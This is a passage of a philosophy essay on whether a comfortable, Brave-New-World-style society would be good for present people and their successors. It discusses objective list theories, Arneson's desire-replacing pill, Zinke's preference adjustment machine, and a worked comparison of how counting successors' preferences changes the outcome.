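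Objective theories of well-being give preferences even less authority. They hold that things such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and freedom are good for people whether or not they want them. A Delta who can't look at a book has lost something, and her not minding is part of the damage. Objective theorists can also easily answer Enoch's question about idealising. If the facts about a person's good are independent of her desires, well-informed preferences can be a better guide to those facts than uninformed ones, just as a watch with a new battery is a better guide to the time.

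The main difficulty for an objective list theory is explaining how something can be good for a person if she wouldn't care about it even when she understood it perfectly. It is also hard to say what belongs on the list. Mond has his own, with health, stability and contentment at the top, and he can point to a whole planet that enjoys them. Philosophers who defend a different list usually appeal to what thoughtful people value on reflection, so they are using reflective preferences as evidence and still face the problems of explaining why people have them. An objective theory also needn't condemn comfort, because freedom from pain is probably on most people's lists. That leaves open how much pain a given amount of freedom or knowledge would justify.

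### Judging for people who would be content

So far the question has been whether a comfortable future would be good for the people considering it. But most of the people living in it would be their successors, whose upbringing would give them different desires. If present people rejected this future, they would be deciding for successors who would be happy to live in it.

In 2006, Arneson devised a thought experiment to test whether new desires can make up for old ones. He imagines that he is married to Sam, attached to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would instantly erase these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, a life close to that of the World State. He knows that the pill would make him more satisfied over his lifetime, so he should take it if satisfaction is all that matters.

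In 1982, John Rawls objected to the idea of "bare persons", who would abandon any loyalty for greater overall satisfaction. Arneson thought that if a friend accidentally swallowed a pill that created new desires, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* argues that taking the pill would be worse for someone who prefers not to. If he refuses it, the desires it would have created never exist, so he hasn't neglected them. A child who refuses to brush her teeth, by contrast, forgets that she will mind the toothache, and her later self will exist and have a complaint.

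Zinke extends the problem to everyone by imagining a preference adjustment machine. The machine deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible desire for whatever is already the case. If the Amazon happens to contain an even number of fish, for example, she will want the number to be even. Plugging everybody in creates what Zinke calls a "brave new world", in which all preferences are satisfied and nothing else has improved. A wish to keep one's present desires offers no protection, because the machine can change that wish first.

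Yet changing people's preferences isn't always wrong. Zinke's example is a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice. Her parents might reasonably encourage her to take up painting. Zinke considers a rule that we should satisfy the preferences people already have, and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. She finds the rule attractive but thinks it probably depends on valuing autonomy or something like it. It can't be justified if satisfied preferences are all that matter.

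None of this settles the case of successors, because a newborn baby has no attachments to replace, while Arneson has a marriage and a career to lose. Every upbringing also gives children desires they didn't choose. An argument that protects existing desires can explain why nobody should give Arneson the pill against his will, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with raising children who will be happy with soma.

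Whose preferences win depends on which ones count. Suppose that 100 people now alive are choosing between two societies, and that these figures show how satisfied each person would be:

| | Comfortable society | Freer society |
|---|---|---|
| Each person now alive | 2 | 8 |
| Each successor, by the tastes they would grow up with | 9 | 6 |

If only the people now alive count, the freer society wins by 800 to 200. If everyone counts equally and there are n successors, the comfortable society wins when

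200 + 9n > 800 + 6n

which means when there are more than 200 of them. However strongly present people object, enough contented successors can outvote them. And since managers can raise the 9 by training children to want less, counting in this way rewards them for doing what Zinke's machine does.

Counting only present people avoids this. Some philosophers would defend it on the grounds that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people. If the comfortable society grows its babies in bottles, its citizens would never exist if we chose the other society, so that choice would deprive them of nothing. But present people's wishes about how later generations should live seem to have limited authority. Many of our ancestors would have been appalled by how few of us go to church, but hardly anyone thinks we should have kept going for their sake. If their wishes don't bind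 us, it is hard to see why ours should bind people in 2300.

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* mentions another option, which is to count only the preferences that will exist whatever we choose. Any baby will dislike electric shocks, so the shocks count against the World State. But a child who never learns about books won't miss them, so her loss doesn't count. The wants that every upbringing produces are mostly for food, safety, company and freedom from pain, so a gentle version of the comfortable society would do very well by this standard.

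Present people could also try to leave the decision to their successors. They could build the comfortable society, teach every child to read and argue, and keep another place open for anyone who wants to leave. If most of the children stayed, their preference would be better evidence than Lenina's, because they would know something about the alternatives. Some would also miss things that Lenina never misses and be less content than she is, which is why Mond keeps the books locked up.
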